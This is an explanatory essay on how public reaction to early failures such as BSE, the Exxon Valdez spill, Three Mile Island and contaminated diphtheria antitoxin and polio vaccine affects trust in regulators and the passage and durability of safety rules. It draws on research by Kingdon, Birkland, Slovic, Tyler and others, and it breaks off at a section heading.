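# How public reaction to early technology failures shapes acceptance of later safety rules

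## What does it mean for the public to accept a safety rule, and why would an early failure change that?

The public accepts a safety rule when people are willing to support it, obey it and leave it in place. Acceptance matters most for new technologies, because these tend to hurt people before anyone has worked out how to regulate them. Vaccines, medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors all went through such a period, and artificial intelligence (AI) is going through it now. When the public learns of an early harm, the reaction can give politicians the support they need to pass strict rules, but it can also make people lose confidence in the officials who must enforce those rules.

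Both things happened in Britain after March 1996, when the government announced that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") had probably passed to humans. Cattle caught this fatal brain disease from feed containing animal remains. That July, the opposition peer Lord Carter told the House of Lords that 49% of people in a recent survey thought government departments were the least trustworthy source of impartial advice on food safety, and that consumers, farmers and food companies increasingly wanted an independent food agency (Hansard, 1996). The government refused, but six months later the agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, announced an independent food safety council, citing "public scepticism about what Ministers and officials say about food safety" (Hansard, 1997). A new government went further and opened the Food Standards Agency in April 2000. One purpose of the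 agency was to help restore confidence in the regulatory system (National Audit Office, 2003).

BSE is only loosely comparable to the cases that matter most here, because beef is not a new technology. The public reaction is still useful to look at because people wanted more regulation and thought less of the regulator at the same time, and for the same reason.

### Terms

An early failure is a publicly known harm, or a serious near-harm, from a technology before its safety rules have settled. A standard example is the Cutter incident of 1955, in which a faulty polio vaccine gave children polio. An airliner crash today would usually not count, because the safety rules for airliners are already settled. Public reaction means whatever people and their politicians think, demand and do once they know about the failure.

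A safety rule is a binding requirement meant to prevent harm from a technology, such as licensing, testing, inspection or a ban. Official advice and company promises are not safety rules. Opposition MPs attacked Hogg's council because it could only have advised and criticised.

### Four outcomes that can move separately

Demand for rules is how much the public and politicians want new or stricter safety rules. Trust in the regulator is confidence that the body in charge is competent, honest and independent. A regulator can lose that trust even if it acted in good faith. According to Hansard (2000), the official inquiry into BSE concluded that the government had believed the risk to humans was remote and had campaigned to reassure people because it feared an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry called the campaign a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

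Uptake is how many people keep using the technology. The Independent reported a 36% fall in demand for British beef and beef products during the crisis. The fall seems to have been partly temporary. In a small pilot survey summarised in Faunalytics' *Influences On Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks*, over a third of respondents had stopped eating British beef, but only for a limited time, and the main lasting effect was on how they saw food safety and its regulation. Whether a fall in uptake is bad depends on the product, since eating less beef for a year does little harm but refusing a good vaccine can be fatal.

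The last outcome is whether the rule survives once attention fades. The Food Standards Agency's *Our history* covers 25 years, so the agency created in response to the food scares has lasted. But an agency can remain while its rules become less strict, so a fair test of survival has to include what the rules still cover.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Suppose 30% of households in a country own a new kind of home battery. A faulty batch catches fire and kills nine people, and journalists discover that the regulator approved the design based on the maker's own test results. Parliament orders yearly inspections of every battery. Over the next four years there are no more deaths, owners begin to resent the inspection fee, and parliament exempts the smaller models, which make up three quarters of the batteries in use.

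| | Before the fire | Six months after | Four years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who want stricter battery rules | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| People who trust the regulator | 65% | 40% | 55% |
| Households with a battery | 30% | 20% | 45% |
| Batteries that need a yearly inspection | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Six months after the fire, demand for rules has risen by 45 points and trust in the regulator has fallen by 25. Out of every 1,000 people, 800 want stricter rules and 600 do not trust the regulator, so at least 400 (800 + 600 − 1,000) want stricter rules from a regulator they do not trust. A pollster could report a strong mandate by asking only about rules, or a crisis by asking only about trust. After four years, the battery is more popular than it was before anyone died, and most of the rule is gone.

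The trade news site Just Food reported on the Food Standards Agency's first consumer survey, which was based on 3,153 face-to-face interviews. The survey found that 90% thought the agency should use its powers to intervene, while only 48% were confident about current food safety measures. If both questions went to the same people, at least 42% wanted intervention and lacked confidence in the existing measures. Confidence in the measures is not quite the same as trust in the regulator, and 52% viewed the agency positively when it was about six months old. Three quarters said they were fairly or very concerned about food safety, but 90% still ate fresh meat.

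### Where a regulator's legitimacy comes from

Regulatory legitimacy is the public's belief that a regulator has the right to set rules and that people should follow them. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defines legitimacy by its effect, which is that people feel obliged to comply even when a policy goes against their own interests and even when they could easily avoid the penalty. Without legitimacy, Scharpf argues, a government must either be ineffective or run a police state. A government also needs more legitimacy for a policy that restricts people's liberty or property than for one that burdens nobody. This is a problem after an early failure, because strict rules need the most legitimacy and the failure may have just reduced it.

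A rule can gain legitimacy from who took part in making it. Scharpf calls this input legitimacy, or "government by the people", and its main instrument is the election. Public consultation is a weaker form. Hansard (1998) records that the British government received over a thousand responses to its plan for the Food Standards Agency, and that the minister in charge found widespread support in them. But people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number of responses reflects who had the chance to speak more than what the country thought.

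A fair procedure is another source, and most of the evidence on it comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler and those who followed Tyler's approach. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe four things people look for:

- voice, meaning a chance to put their case before the decision
- neutrality, meaning consistent decisions on the facts, under rules that people can understand
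- respect for their rights and dignity
- reason to trust the motives of whoever decides

Tyler's best-known study began with telephone interviews of 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts, their attitudes and their own law-breaking, and followed up with 804 of them a year later. Across this line of research, people judge an authority more by how it treated them than by whether they got what they wanted. For instance, about 30% of the problems people called the police about went unsolved, but this mattered less to their view of the police than how officers handled the request. On a subject closer to safety rules, Tyler and Mentovich cite an Australian study of COVID-19 restrictions in which feeling a duty to support the authorities predicted compliance better than self-interest or worry about health. They add that fairness matters both when officials write a rule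 and when they apply it.

We are cautious about applying these findings to technology. Compliance in these studies is often self-reported, and in the first Chicago wave all 1,575 respondents said they had never shoplifted. Tyler and Mentovich call for more research on public health because so much of the evidence concerns crime. It also seems relevant that almost nobody meets a drug or reactor inspector. Most people can judge the fairness of the agencies that employ them only from the news, and a failure may be the first news they get of an agency. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, the political scientist Vivien Schmidt (2010) uses a broader term, "throughput", for the quality of what happens inside government between public input and policy result, including its openness and accountability.

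The remaining source is results, which Scharpf calls output legitimacy, or "government for the people". It rests on the belief that policies solve common problems effectively. For a safety regulator, this means that few people get hurt. People notice a failure much more easily than they notice this kind of success, and a failure directly damages their belief that the policies work.

An early failure can also damage the other two kinds of legitimacy. In November 1996 the campaigner Andrew Pudephatt (1996) cited a Consumers' Association survey in which more than 70% of people thought the government had withheld information about the risks of BSE. More than two thirds believed that the influence of food producers had led to a policy against consumers' interests. Pudephatt was arguing for a freedom of information act and chose figures that supported his case, but the complaints in them are about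 secrecy and influence over the government as well as unsafe beef. Scharpf argues that strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness in another. The design of the Food Standards Agency fits that view. It held its board meetings in public and had a legal duty to consult, which gave people some reason to accept it before it had any safety record.

### Two rival expectations

Scholars disagree about how scandals affect government. *The impact of political scandals on political support (2010)* describes a "functional" theory, in which political scandals can have positive effects, and a "dysfunctional" theory, in which they harm the political system. The debate about safety includes positions closely similar to both.

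On the hopeful view, scandal builds public support for regulation. Before anyone is hurt, a rule's burdens are plain and its benefits hypothetical. A visible harm makes the benefits easier to see, and politicians find it useful to back a proposal they had ignored for years. Political scientists study such moments as focusing events and policy windows. Distrust may even make people more willing to accept rules. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compares up to 57 countries and finds that those where people trust each other less regulate business more heavily. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a firm. In the paper's model, people who expect entrepreneurs to pollute or cheat vote to restrict them, even though the officials who apply the restrictions may take bribes. Consistent with the model, distrustful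 people in surveys want more state control even when they think the state is corrupt, because they fear unchecked companies more. However, the evidence concerns business and labour regulation rather than safety rules, and the correlation did not hold among the poorer countries.

The pessimistic view is that a regulator's warnings and reassurances lose their force if people stop believing it, because hardly anyone can check for themselves whether a vaccine is safe or a product must come off the shelves. Tyler and Mentovich note that suspicion of health authorities' motives can undermine people's willingness to follow their advice. Punishment is a poor substitute for trust, because it requires constant monitoring and can weaken the habit of complying willingly. Distrust also may not keep producing demand for rules. Pitlik and Kouba (2015), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger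 support for government intervention?*, used survey answers from about 130,000 people in forty countries. They argue that where mistrust of the state outweighs mistrust of companies, there is no reason to expect distrustful people to want more intervention.

Much of the disagreement depends on whom people blame. Pitlik and Kouba found that confidence in companies shapes attitudes to government intervention more than confidence in the state does. *Why does the confidence in companies...* (Czeglédi, 2022) pooled the results of many country-level analyses and found that only trust in companies mattered. If this carries over to safety, a failure that people blame on a manufacturer should raise demand for rules, while one they blame on the regulator should lower trust with little change in demand. Both expectations would then be right, because one is about demand for rules and the other is about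 trust.

Lost trust can also be regained, at least if a new body can take over. In a survey cited in Hansard (2002), 71% of British consumers had heard of the Food Standards Agency, and about 80% of those trusted it, or roughly 57% of all consumers. A scare does not always lower trust, either. During the American mad cow scare, Gallup found that 31% of Americans had "a great deal" of confidence in the federal government to keep food safe, up from 19% in July 2002.

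None of these figures proves that a failure caused the change that followed it. Proof would ideally come from comparing a country that had the failure with an identical one that did not, but no such country exists. News, products and reforms also cross borders. The European Union was planning its own food authority in the same period, and Just Food reported that its aims also included restoring consumer confidence. Other events may have contributed to the change too. When Hogg announced the food safety council, a lethal outbreak of *E. coli* food poisoning had just struck central Scotland, a general election was months away, and the Labour Party had been proposing an independent agency since 1988. One MP told Hogg that the report on the outbreak was the immediate trigger for the change, but Hogg denied it and pointed to a year of BSE. Existing rules can also affect how far people trust one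 another, which is why Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with distrust leading to regulation rather than as proof. In the BSE case, the closest thing to a clean measurement came about by luck. Smith's *How now, mad‐cow?* recounts that a survey of meat consumers in central Scotland was already under way when the government made its announcement in March 1996. The researchers questioned 50 of the same people again within three days, and their trust in sources of information appeared to have fallen. An election or another outbreak was unlikely to affect the results in so short a time, but three days are also too few to tell whether the loss lasted, and 50 people in one region are a small sample.

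## How does a failure turn into law, and how often does it?

When a failure leads to a law, it usually does so in six steps. Something harms people, and the media report it. Politicians, companies and victims argue about who is to blame, and groups that already wanted change mobilise around the event. Someone puts forward an existing proposal, and the legislature votes on it. The process can stop at any step.

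The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill went through all of them. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground and spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound. Television showed oiled birds and sea mammals in what Americans considered pristine wilderness. People disagreed about the cause. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2019) mentions lax tanker regulation, an inattentive crew and the country's appetite for petroleum. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named the spill more often when they did, while oil companies testified less often and preferred to discuss spills in general. Congress had been trying since 1975 to agree on a national law about who pays for oil spills, so a proposal already existed. The House passed its version 375 to 5, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in 1990.

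### Why a proposal has to be waiting

The standard account of this process comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon describes three "streams" that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people in and around government regard as problems. The policy stream contains proposals, which experts and advocates keep refining whether or not anyone is paying attention. The politics stream consists of the national mood, election results and the balance of power in government. A policy window opens briefly when someone can join a problem to a proposal while the politics are favourable.

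A focusing event can open the policy window by forcing a problem onto the agenda, but Kingdon thought that it rarely does so alone, since people may dismiss one disaster as a fluke until another soon afterward suggests a trend. Birkland notes that every mention of air accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and two aircraft collided over San Diego within about a year of each other.

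Kingdon's theory predicts that a failure will produce a law only if a proposal already exists and the politics allow it, and that the law will look much like what its advocates wanted before the failure. The American drug law of 1938, which Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, had started as a bill five years earlier. Surminski and co-authors studied New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and concluded that how much action a disaster prompts may depend heavily on earlier planning, partly because officials have so little time to think during the emergency.

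### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) narrowed the idea of a focusing event and made it easier to test. A potential focusing event is sudden and rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm is coming, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at the same time, so companies and officials cannot prepare their own account first. It is only "potential" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention it drew.

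The theory predicts that attention will grow with the damage, the number of people at risk, the news coverage and the number of groups that speak up. It also predicts that groups that want change will gain influence relative to groups that defend existing policy. If nobody has organised to demand change, even a terrible event should lead to little beyond help for the victims.

| Event | Who mobilised | What happened |
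|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Scientists and engineers | Congress debated prevention as well as relief |
| Hurricanes | Few organised groups | Congress debated relief |
| Oil spills | Environmental groups | *Exxon Valdez* broke a long deadlock |
| Nuclear accidents | Supporters and opponents, already polarised | Three Mile Island had less concrete results |

The difference between earthquakes and hurricanes shows how much an organised group matters. According to MIT OpenCourseWare slides on the theory, congressional witnesses who spoke about a specific earthquake mostly discussed disaster relief, but those who spoke about earthquakes in general mostly discussed the federal programme to reduce earthquake damage. With hurricanes, both kinds of witness mostly discussed relief. Politicians get more credit for helping people after a storm than for preventing damage, and relief also gets more money.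 Birkland, in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), reports that from 1988 to mid-1996 one of the main federal prevention programmes received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief, although a later study estimated that each dollar of prevention yields four dollars of benefits.

Congress responded less to Three Mile Island, a partial reactor meltdown in Pennsylvania in 1979, than the accident's fame would suggest. The accident did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed nobody. The nuclear industry was therefore much readier to testify than the oil companies were after *Exxon Valdez*, and it argued that backup safety systems had worked. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were also so far apart by then that each side found another argument in the accident and few people changed their minds. Much reform had already happened, too. Congress had replaced the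 Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, with a body that was mainly a regulator. The accident still affected safety rules in ways that a count of new statutes would miss, because the new regulator tightened operator training and emergency planning under powers it already had.

### Do policymakers learn what went wrong?

A disaster increases attention to a problem, but it can also multiply the explanations offered for it. The event becomes a symbol that each group interprets to suit its own proposal. Birkland originally suggested that a disaster reveals its causes, so that policymakers learn about the real problem and fix it, but in the 2019 paper Birkland calls this view "at best incomplete".

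Birkland uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as one example. The hijackers' method was fairly simple. They carried small weapons through airport checks and broke into cockpits. Congress acted on screening and cockpit doors, but it also took up many other aviation security ideas, most of them older than the attacks. It also passed the Patriot Act, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission began work more than a year after the attacks and published its report when these laws were already in force.

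After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and school funding. Congress settled on harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security and violence prevention. According to Birkland, it did so because it has little power over the content of entertainment, it does not run schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control.

Birkland now expects the number of proposed solutions to rise sharply after an event, then fall as people notice which ones are illegal, expensive or politically hopeless. This favours defenders of existing policy, who only need to wait. A new law is also weak evidence that anyone has understood the failure, since it may have been chosen because it was the easiest proposal to find.

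### How alarm spreads and trust falls

In *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) argued that people also treat an accident as a signal of what else might go wrong, so the number of deaths does not determine how strongly they react. A train crash can kill many people and cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a reactor or a genetics laboratory, can cause far more alarm because people take it as a sign that the experts are not in control. New technologies are unfamiliar almost by definition, so their early failures should send an unusually strong signal.

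*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes how public concern about a hazard grows or fades. Most people learn about a hazard second-hand, from journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, who each select some facts, drop others and add an interpretation. The public may then avoid the product, sue the maker or demand regulation, and these reactions become news themselves. The effects can spread from one product to a whole industry. The same process can also reduce concern, and some serious hazards, such as radon gas in homes, attract very little. The framework explains why the amount of coverage a hazard receives may not match the damage it does, but it is better at explaining a panic afterwards than at predicting one. Critics also object to the word "amplification" because it implies that experts know the correct level of concern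 and the public has exaggerated it.

Trust in the regulator is more fragile than alarm. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic reported asking students to rate how much 45 invented news items about a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. Slovic gives several reasons for this:

- A failure is a definite event, while years of safe operation are hard to notice.
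- People give bad news more weight than good news.
- People find sources of bad news more believable.
- Someone who distrusts an agency avoids contact with it, or interprets what it does in the light of that distrust, and so has little chance to change their mind.

The students were rating imaginary events, and real ones might affect their trust differently than they predicted. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar imbalance in a British survey on genetically modified food, but also found that people tended to interpret events to fit their existing views. A failure may therefore reduce trust in a regulator less if people trusted it beforehand.

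The only good news that had a large effect in Slovic's study was the creation of a local citizens' board with legal authority to close the plant. Safety rules like this one, which give the public some control, may therefore repair some of the trust that a failure destroys.

### The contest over blame

Whom people blame for a failure may decide whether it raises demand for rules or lowers trust, so companies and regulators both have a strong reason to influence whom people blame. *Crisis Exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) examines such disputes over blame in 15 crises. It defines crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of crisis rhetoric to change how much support politicians or policies have. Both politicians in office and their critics do this.

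After a failure, people first disagree about whether there is a crisis at all. Some say the event was an unfortunate incident that needs no political response. Others accept that it was serious but present it as an outside threat, against which existing institutions should be defended. Still others say it exposed a fault in existing policy, which must change. Advocates of a new safety rule need the public to accept this last account. After Three Mile Island, the industry tried to prevent that by claiming that the safety systems had worked.

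People argue about who should be held responsible for a failure as well as about what policy should change. An official can resign while the rules stay the same, or keep their job by backing a new law. Boin and colleagues suggest that leaders do better when they are fairly new in office, when the cause seems to lie outside their control, and when experts rather than rival politicians run the inquiry. These suggestions come from a small set of cases, and the outcome of an inquiry may also affect how people later describe the cause.

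Blame can help or hinder a new rule. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, lists an identifiable victim and an identifiable villain among the features of a crisis that may affect the response. But Nohrstedt (2022), in *The transformative potential of disasters*, warns that blame can make the people responsible for reform defensive. An official who expects to lose their job over an honest account of a failure has little reason to give one, and others need that account to write a good rule.

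### Famous cases are famous because they produced laws

The evidence so far relies heavily on well-known disasters, and one objection is that people remember the ones that led to laws. Scholars who study only those will conclude that disasters cause laws, however often disasters lead to none. Birkland concedes that researchers may be selecting their cases in this way. So does *Policy Shock*, the main comparative work on the subject, which covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in America, Europe and Japan. In its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases where some regulatory change typically followed, because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant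 change. They also point out that some rules, such as the American acid rain programme of 1990, need no crisis.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 makes it even harder to generalise from *Exxon Valdez*. The drilling rig's explosion killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez* spilled. A bill to tighten drilling safety passed the House but died in the Senate. The government did issue new rules and split up the agency that had overseen drilling, but Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, asks whether the response was limited or cosmetic.

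The economist Matthew Kahn (2007), in *Environmental Disasters as Risk Regulation Catalysts?*, tested whether disasters change votes. Kahn took 380 environmental bills that the US House of Representatives voted on between 1973 and 2002 and picked out 15 that were tied to one of five disasters:

- the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal, New York
- the accident at Three Mile Island
- the chemical leak at Bhopal, India
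- the reactor explosion at Chernobyl
- the *Exxon Valdez* spill

The study compared each member's votes on the disaster bills with the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year. Members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to vote for the environmental side on the disaster bills, the opposite of what we would expect if disasters shock politicians into action. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss the vote, against an average absence rate of 9.8%.

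Kahn attributes the fall in support to environmentalists in Congress using the disasters to propose stricter bills. Sponsors of disaster bills took the environmental side in 73% of votes on average, compared with 57% for sponsors of ordinary environmental bills. Over a slightly shorter period, controlling for the sponsor's voting record reduced the fall in support from 3.3 points to 0.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So politicians may be about as willing to support any given rule after a disaster as before, while advocates ask them for stricter rules.

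Support also varied widely around the average. It was 15 points higher than usual on Love Canal bills and 27 points lower on Chernobyl bills. Members who took no money from corporations became 5.7 points more likely to take the environmental side on disaster bills. This effect shrank by 7.5 points for each additional tenth of a member's funding that came from corporations, which implies that it disappears at about 8% corporate funding.

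Kahn's design probably understates the effect of disasters. If *Exxon Valdez* made members more pro-environment on every issue that year, comparing bills within the same year would not show it. Kahn also used votes chosen by an environmental group, which generally leaves out near-unanimous votes like the 375 to 5 vote that passed the oil spill bill. The study therefore seems to be stronger evidence about fights over how strict a law should be than about whether a law passes at all.

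More recent research on gun policy finds the same gap between public reaction and legislators' votes. *Public mass shootings cause large surges...* by Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023) shows that highly publicised shootings consistently lead more people to search for information on gun policy, discuss it and sign petitions. But Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings*, examined 28 shootings and the voting records of 1,864 legislators in six states, and found that legislators whose districts had a shooting did not, on average, change how they voted. They also interviewed five current or former California legislators, most of whom believed that they had responded. One Republican recalled a warning from the party that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in the next election. This study too compares some legislators with others, so it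 could miss a shooting that changed how all of them voted. Guns are also an old and bitterly partisan issue, so they are a hard test for the theory.

The broadest evidence covers natural hazards. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries' scores for their disaster-prevention policies between 2007 and 2015. Sixty-three countries reported improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Governments scored themselves, and only on policies for reducing disaster risk. Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) points out that the earthquake and tsunami behind the Fukushima nuclear accident changed Japan's energy policy, which the study did not measure.

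A reasonable reply to the selection objection is that early failures of new technologies differ from floods and shootings. In a 2022 CNDS interview, *When do disasters spark transformative policy change and why*, Nohrstedt says that events which reveal a new or underestimated threat are more likely to start a wide debate about preparedness. A country that floods every year has already had that debate, and may be too busy with repairs to have it again. Balleisen says that whether change is significant or cosmetic also depends on whether the government had already invested in reforms that others had blocked, how severe the harm was, whether people feel that it could happen to them, and whether similar crises keep occurring. Nobody has a complete list of early technology failures, so we can't calculate how many led to law. The evidence suggests that a failure makes a law more likely mainly when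 these conditions hold. The average effect across all disasters could still be close to zero.

Even when a law passes, the programme it creates may be small. According to Kahn, the scheme that followed Bhopal, which makes factories report their toxic emissions, cost $6.6 million of the US environmental agency's $8.37 billion budget in 2004. The Superfund programme that followed Love Canal was much larger, and had spent about $30 billion on 1,500 waste sites by 2000. Kahn attributes much of Superfund's size to the enormous number of abandoned sites, which had no active owner whom the government could fine or shame into cleaning up.

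### Are these rules hasty, and do they last?

The most developed criticism of post-crisis rules comes from financial regulation. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Senate passed the final Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 99 votes to 0, a month after WorldCom's fraud became public. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano argued that Congress had adopted proposals already in circulation without checking whether they worked. One barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Romano found that most existing research gave no reason to expect such a ban to improve audits. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Kingdon's policy windows, because a proposal that is ready when a window opens may still be bad. Romano also worries that bad laws are hard to repeal, and has recommended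 that crisis laws expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

John Coffee (2012), another law professor, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*. Coffee argues that ordinary investors are numerous and badly organised, while the financial industry is concentrated and lobbies constantly, so a crisis is one of the few times when investors can win. Afterwards the public loses interest and the industry gets the rules softened, a pattern Coffee calls the "regulatory sine curve". An expiry date would end the rules automatically, to the industry's benefit, so Coffee would rather have imperfect laws passed during a crisis than wait for a calm period in which nothing passes.

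Both of them think that crises produce flawed laws, but they disagree about whether the greater danger is keeping bad rules or losing good ones. The answer may depend on who bears the cost. A rule that burdens a few well-organised companies seems much more likely to be weakened over time than one whose costs nobody notices. Attention fades quickly enough for this to happen unobserved. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings during the 1979–80 Congress and three during the 1987–88 Congress.

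Haste is also less of a problem than the date on a statute suggests. Balleisen notes that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because agencies have to work out the causes and write detailed rules. The Oil Pollution Act drew on 14 years of argument. But a slow process also gives lobbyists more chances to influence the rules, and it leaves a lot to regulators. In *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, James (2022) compares American banking with asset management from 2008 to 2018 and finds that the strictness of regulation varied between the industries and over time, partly because of what regulators believed its purpose was.

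Prevention programmes can disappear if no law protects them. In 1997 the US disaster agency created Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. Many people credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle in the 2001 earthquake, but the Bush administration ended it that year. Birkland thinks the programme was easy to end because the agency's director had started it without a mandate from Congress, and few local supporters fought for it.

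A statute gives better protection, but legislators can still weaken it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and a Federal Reserve review concluded the next month that the looser approach had made supervision less effective. The stricter rules might not have saved the bank, since its managers had taken large interest-rate risks, which supervisors noticed but were slow to act on.

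## Did contaminated vaccines weaken trust even as they brought stricter controls?

Contaminated vaccines in the United States both weakened trust and brought stricter controls, but the controls have lasted much longer than any loss of trust researchers have measured. This pattern first appeared in St. Louis in 1901, with a medicine for diphtheria, an infection that then killed many children.

### The antitoxin deaths of 1901

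Doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin, a serum made from the blood of immune horses. AAI's *Hero Horses in the Fight Against Disease* recounts that St. Louis made its own from the blood of a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim. The city's bacteriologist drew blood from Jim on 30 September 1901, and two days later the horse fell ill with tetanus and was put down. According to US Deadly Events' *1901 — Oct 19-Nov 7, Tetanus tainted (horse blood) diphtheria antitoxin, St Louis*, the serum from 30 September was ordered destroyed, but some of it still reached patients. A doctor gave it to six-year-old Bessie Baker, who had severe diphtheria, and to her younger sister and brother as a precaution. All three died of tetanus. In total, the serum killed 13 children.

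The people who made the St. Louis antitoxin may have been negligent but had broken no law, because producers of such medicines were almost entirely unregulated, according to the Wellcome Collection. A history by the FDA, the American food and drug regulator, notes that federal regulation had been discussed but not introduced. Children in Camden, New Jersey, also died of tetanus that autumn after smallpox vaccination, which made the St. Louis deaths look less like an isolated accident. In 1902 Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to hold a licence, accept regular inspections and meet labelling standards. Ordinary medicines had no comparable check until 1938.

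Meanwhile, parents across the country refused antitoxin for their children, and the diphtheria death rate in Chicago rose by a third. If the refusals caused that rise, more children probably died because of the scare than from the serum. But diphtheria came in waves, and one city's death rate is weak evidence of a national change in behaviour. There were no opinion polls in 1901, so we don't know whether the new law reassured anyone.

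### How live virus got into the polio vaccine

The 1902 Act was still the basic law when the first polio vaccine arrived half a century later. The vaccine had unusual public goodwill. Polio had paralysed more than 21,000 Americans in 1952, and according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Women's Work* (2025), more people in 1954 knew about the vaccine's field trial than could give the president's full name. Michigan Public (2021) reports that parents volunteered 600,000 children for the trial and that years of donating to the cause had made people feel invested in it. Still, Gallup found in 1954 that 53% of Americans expected the vaccine to work and 33% were unsure, while 60% would take it themselves.

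On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that the trial had succeeded, and the government licensed six manufacturers the same day. One of them was Cutter Laboratories, a family-owned company in Berkeley, California.

Jonas Salk's vaccine was made of poliovirus killed with formaldehyde. Manufacturers relied on a prediction of how fast the virus would die. Suppose that formaldehyde destroys nine tenths of the remaining virus every day. A batch that starts with a million live particles per dose should then have one per dose after six days and one per thousand doses after nine. Tests could not detect so few, so their number had to be calculated. But some of the virus died more slowly than predicted, which Roos attributes to proteins that clumped together and kept the formaldehyde from reaching all of it. Other manufacturers besides Cutter had this problem. The Public Health Service's *Technical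 Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) concluded that manufacturers had fairly often found live virus in vaccine after the treatment should have killed it all.

Safety tests meant to catch such batches could miss them because they examined only a sample. If one dose in a thousand contains live virus, a test of 100 doses will miss it about 90% of the time, and a batch of 50,000 will contain 50 doses that can infect a child. The test on monkeys was also less sensitive than the newer test on cultured cells.

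Before release, the government had completed its own cell-culture tests on about half of the batches and monkey tests on only six. It mostly relied on the manufacturers' paperwork, which covered only the batches they wanted to sell, so officials could not see how many a company had thrown away. The field trial had been much stricter. Three laboratories tested the vaccine, and PharmaLive's *Polio Vaccine Found Safe And Effective 60 Years Ago* reports that a manufacturer had to make 11 clean batches in a row. Cutter's staff, by contrast, discarded any batch they suspected and hoped they had caught every contaminated one.

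Officials had reason to worry before April 1955. In March 1954, two of the first six experimental batches failed the government's safety tests and two more failed the manufacturers' own, which delayed the trial by a month. The next ten batches showed no live virus, and in April 1954 an advisory committee recommended that the trial go ahead.

### The recall, the halt and the restart

The Public Health Service heard of the first case, in Chicago, on 25 April, and of five more in California the next day. The children had fallen ill about a week after vaccination, some in places with no other polio, and the paralysis tended to start in the injected limb. On 27 April the surgeon general, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to withdraw its vaccine. The company agreed, and within an hour it had told all its distributors.

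Vaccination with the other companies' products continued at first, and an expert panel supported this on 30 April. A smaller panel then saw the manufacturers' full records, including those for failed batches, and suggested waiting until scientists had visited every plant. On 7 May Scheele recommended stopping all polio vaccination, a precautionary pause of a kind that health agencies have since used with other vaccines. The pause ended in stages as officials cleared vaccine from Parke Davis on 13 May, Eli Lilly on 15 May, and Wyeth and Pitman-Moore on 1 June.

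Investigators also established the cause unusually fast. Among children who had received Cutter vaccine in school clinics, they found 35 cases of polio, compared with about five expected. In 43 of the 55 paralysed patients with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb, much as it did in deliberately infected monkeys. The agency now known as the CDC issued daily reports, and *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* reports that the *New York Times* printed them on its front page for a month.

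One batch of Wyeth's vaccine remained under suspicion because a few cases followed its use, though repeated tests found no live virus in it. Officials disclosed this in the June report, and in January 1956 the investigators wrote in a public health journal that the cases raised "strong suspicion of some explanation other than coincidence".

### Why the casualty figures differ

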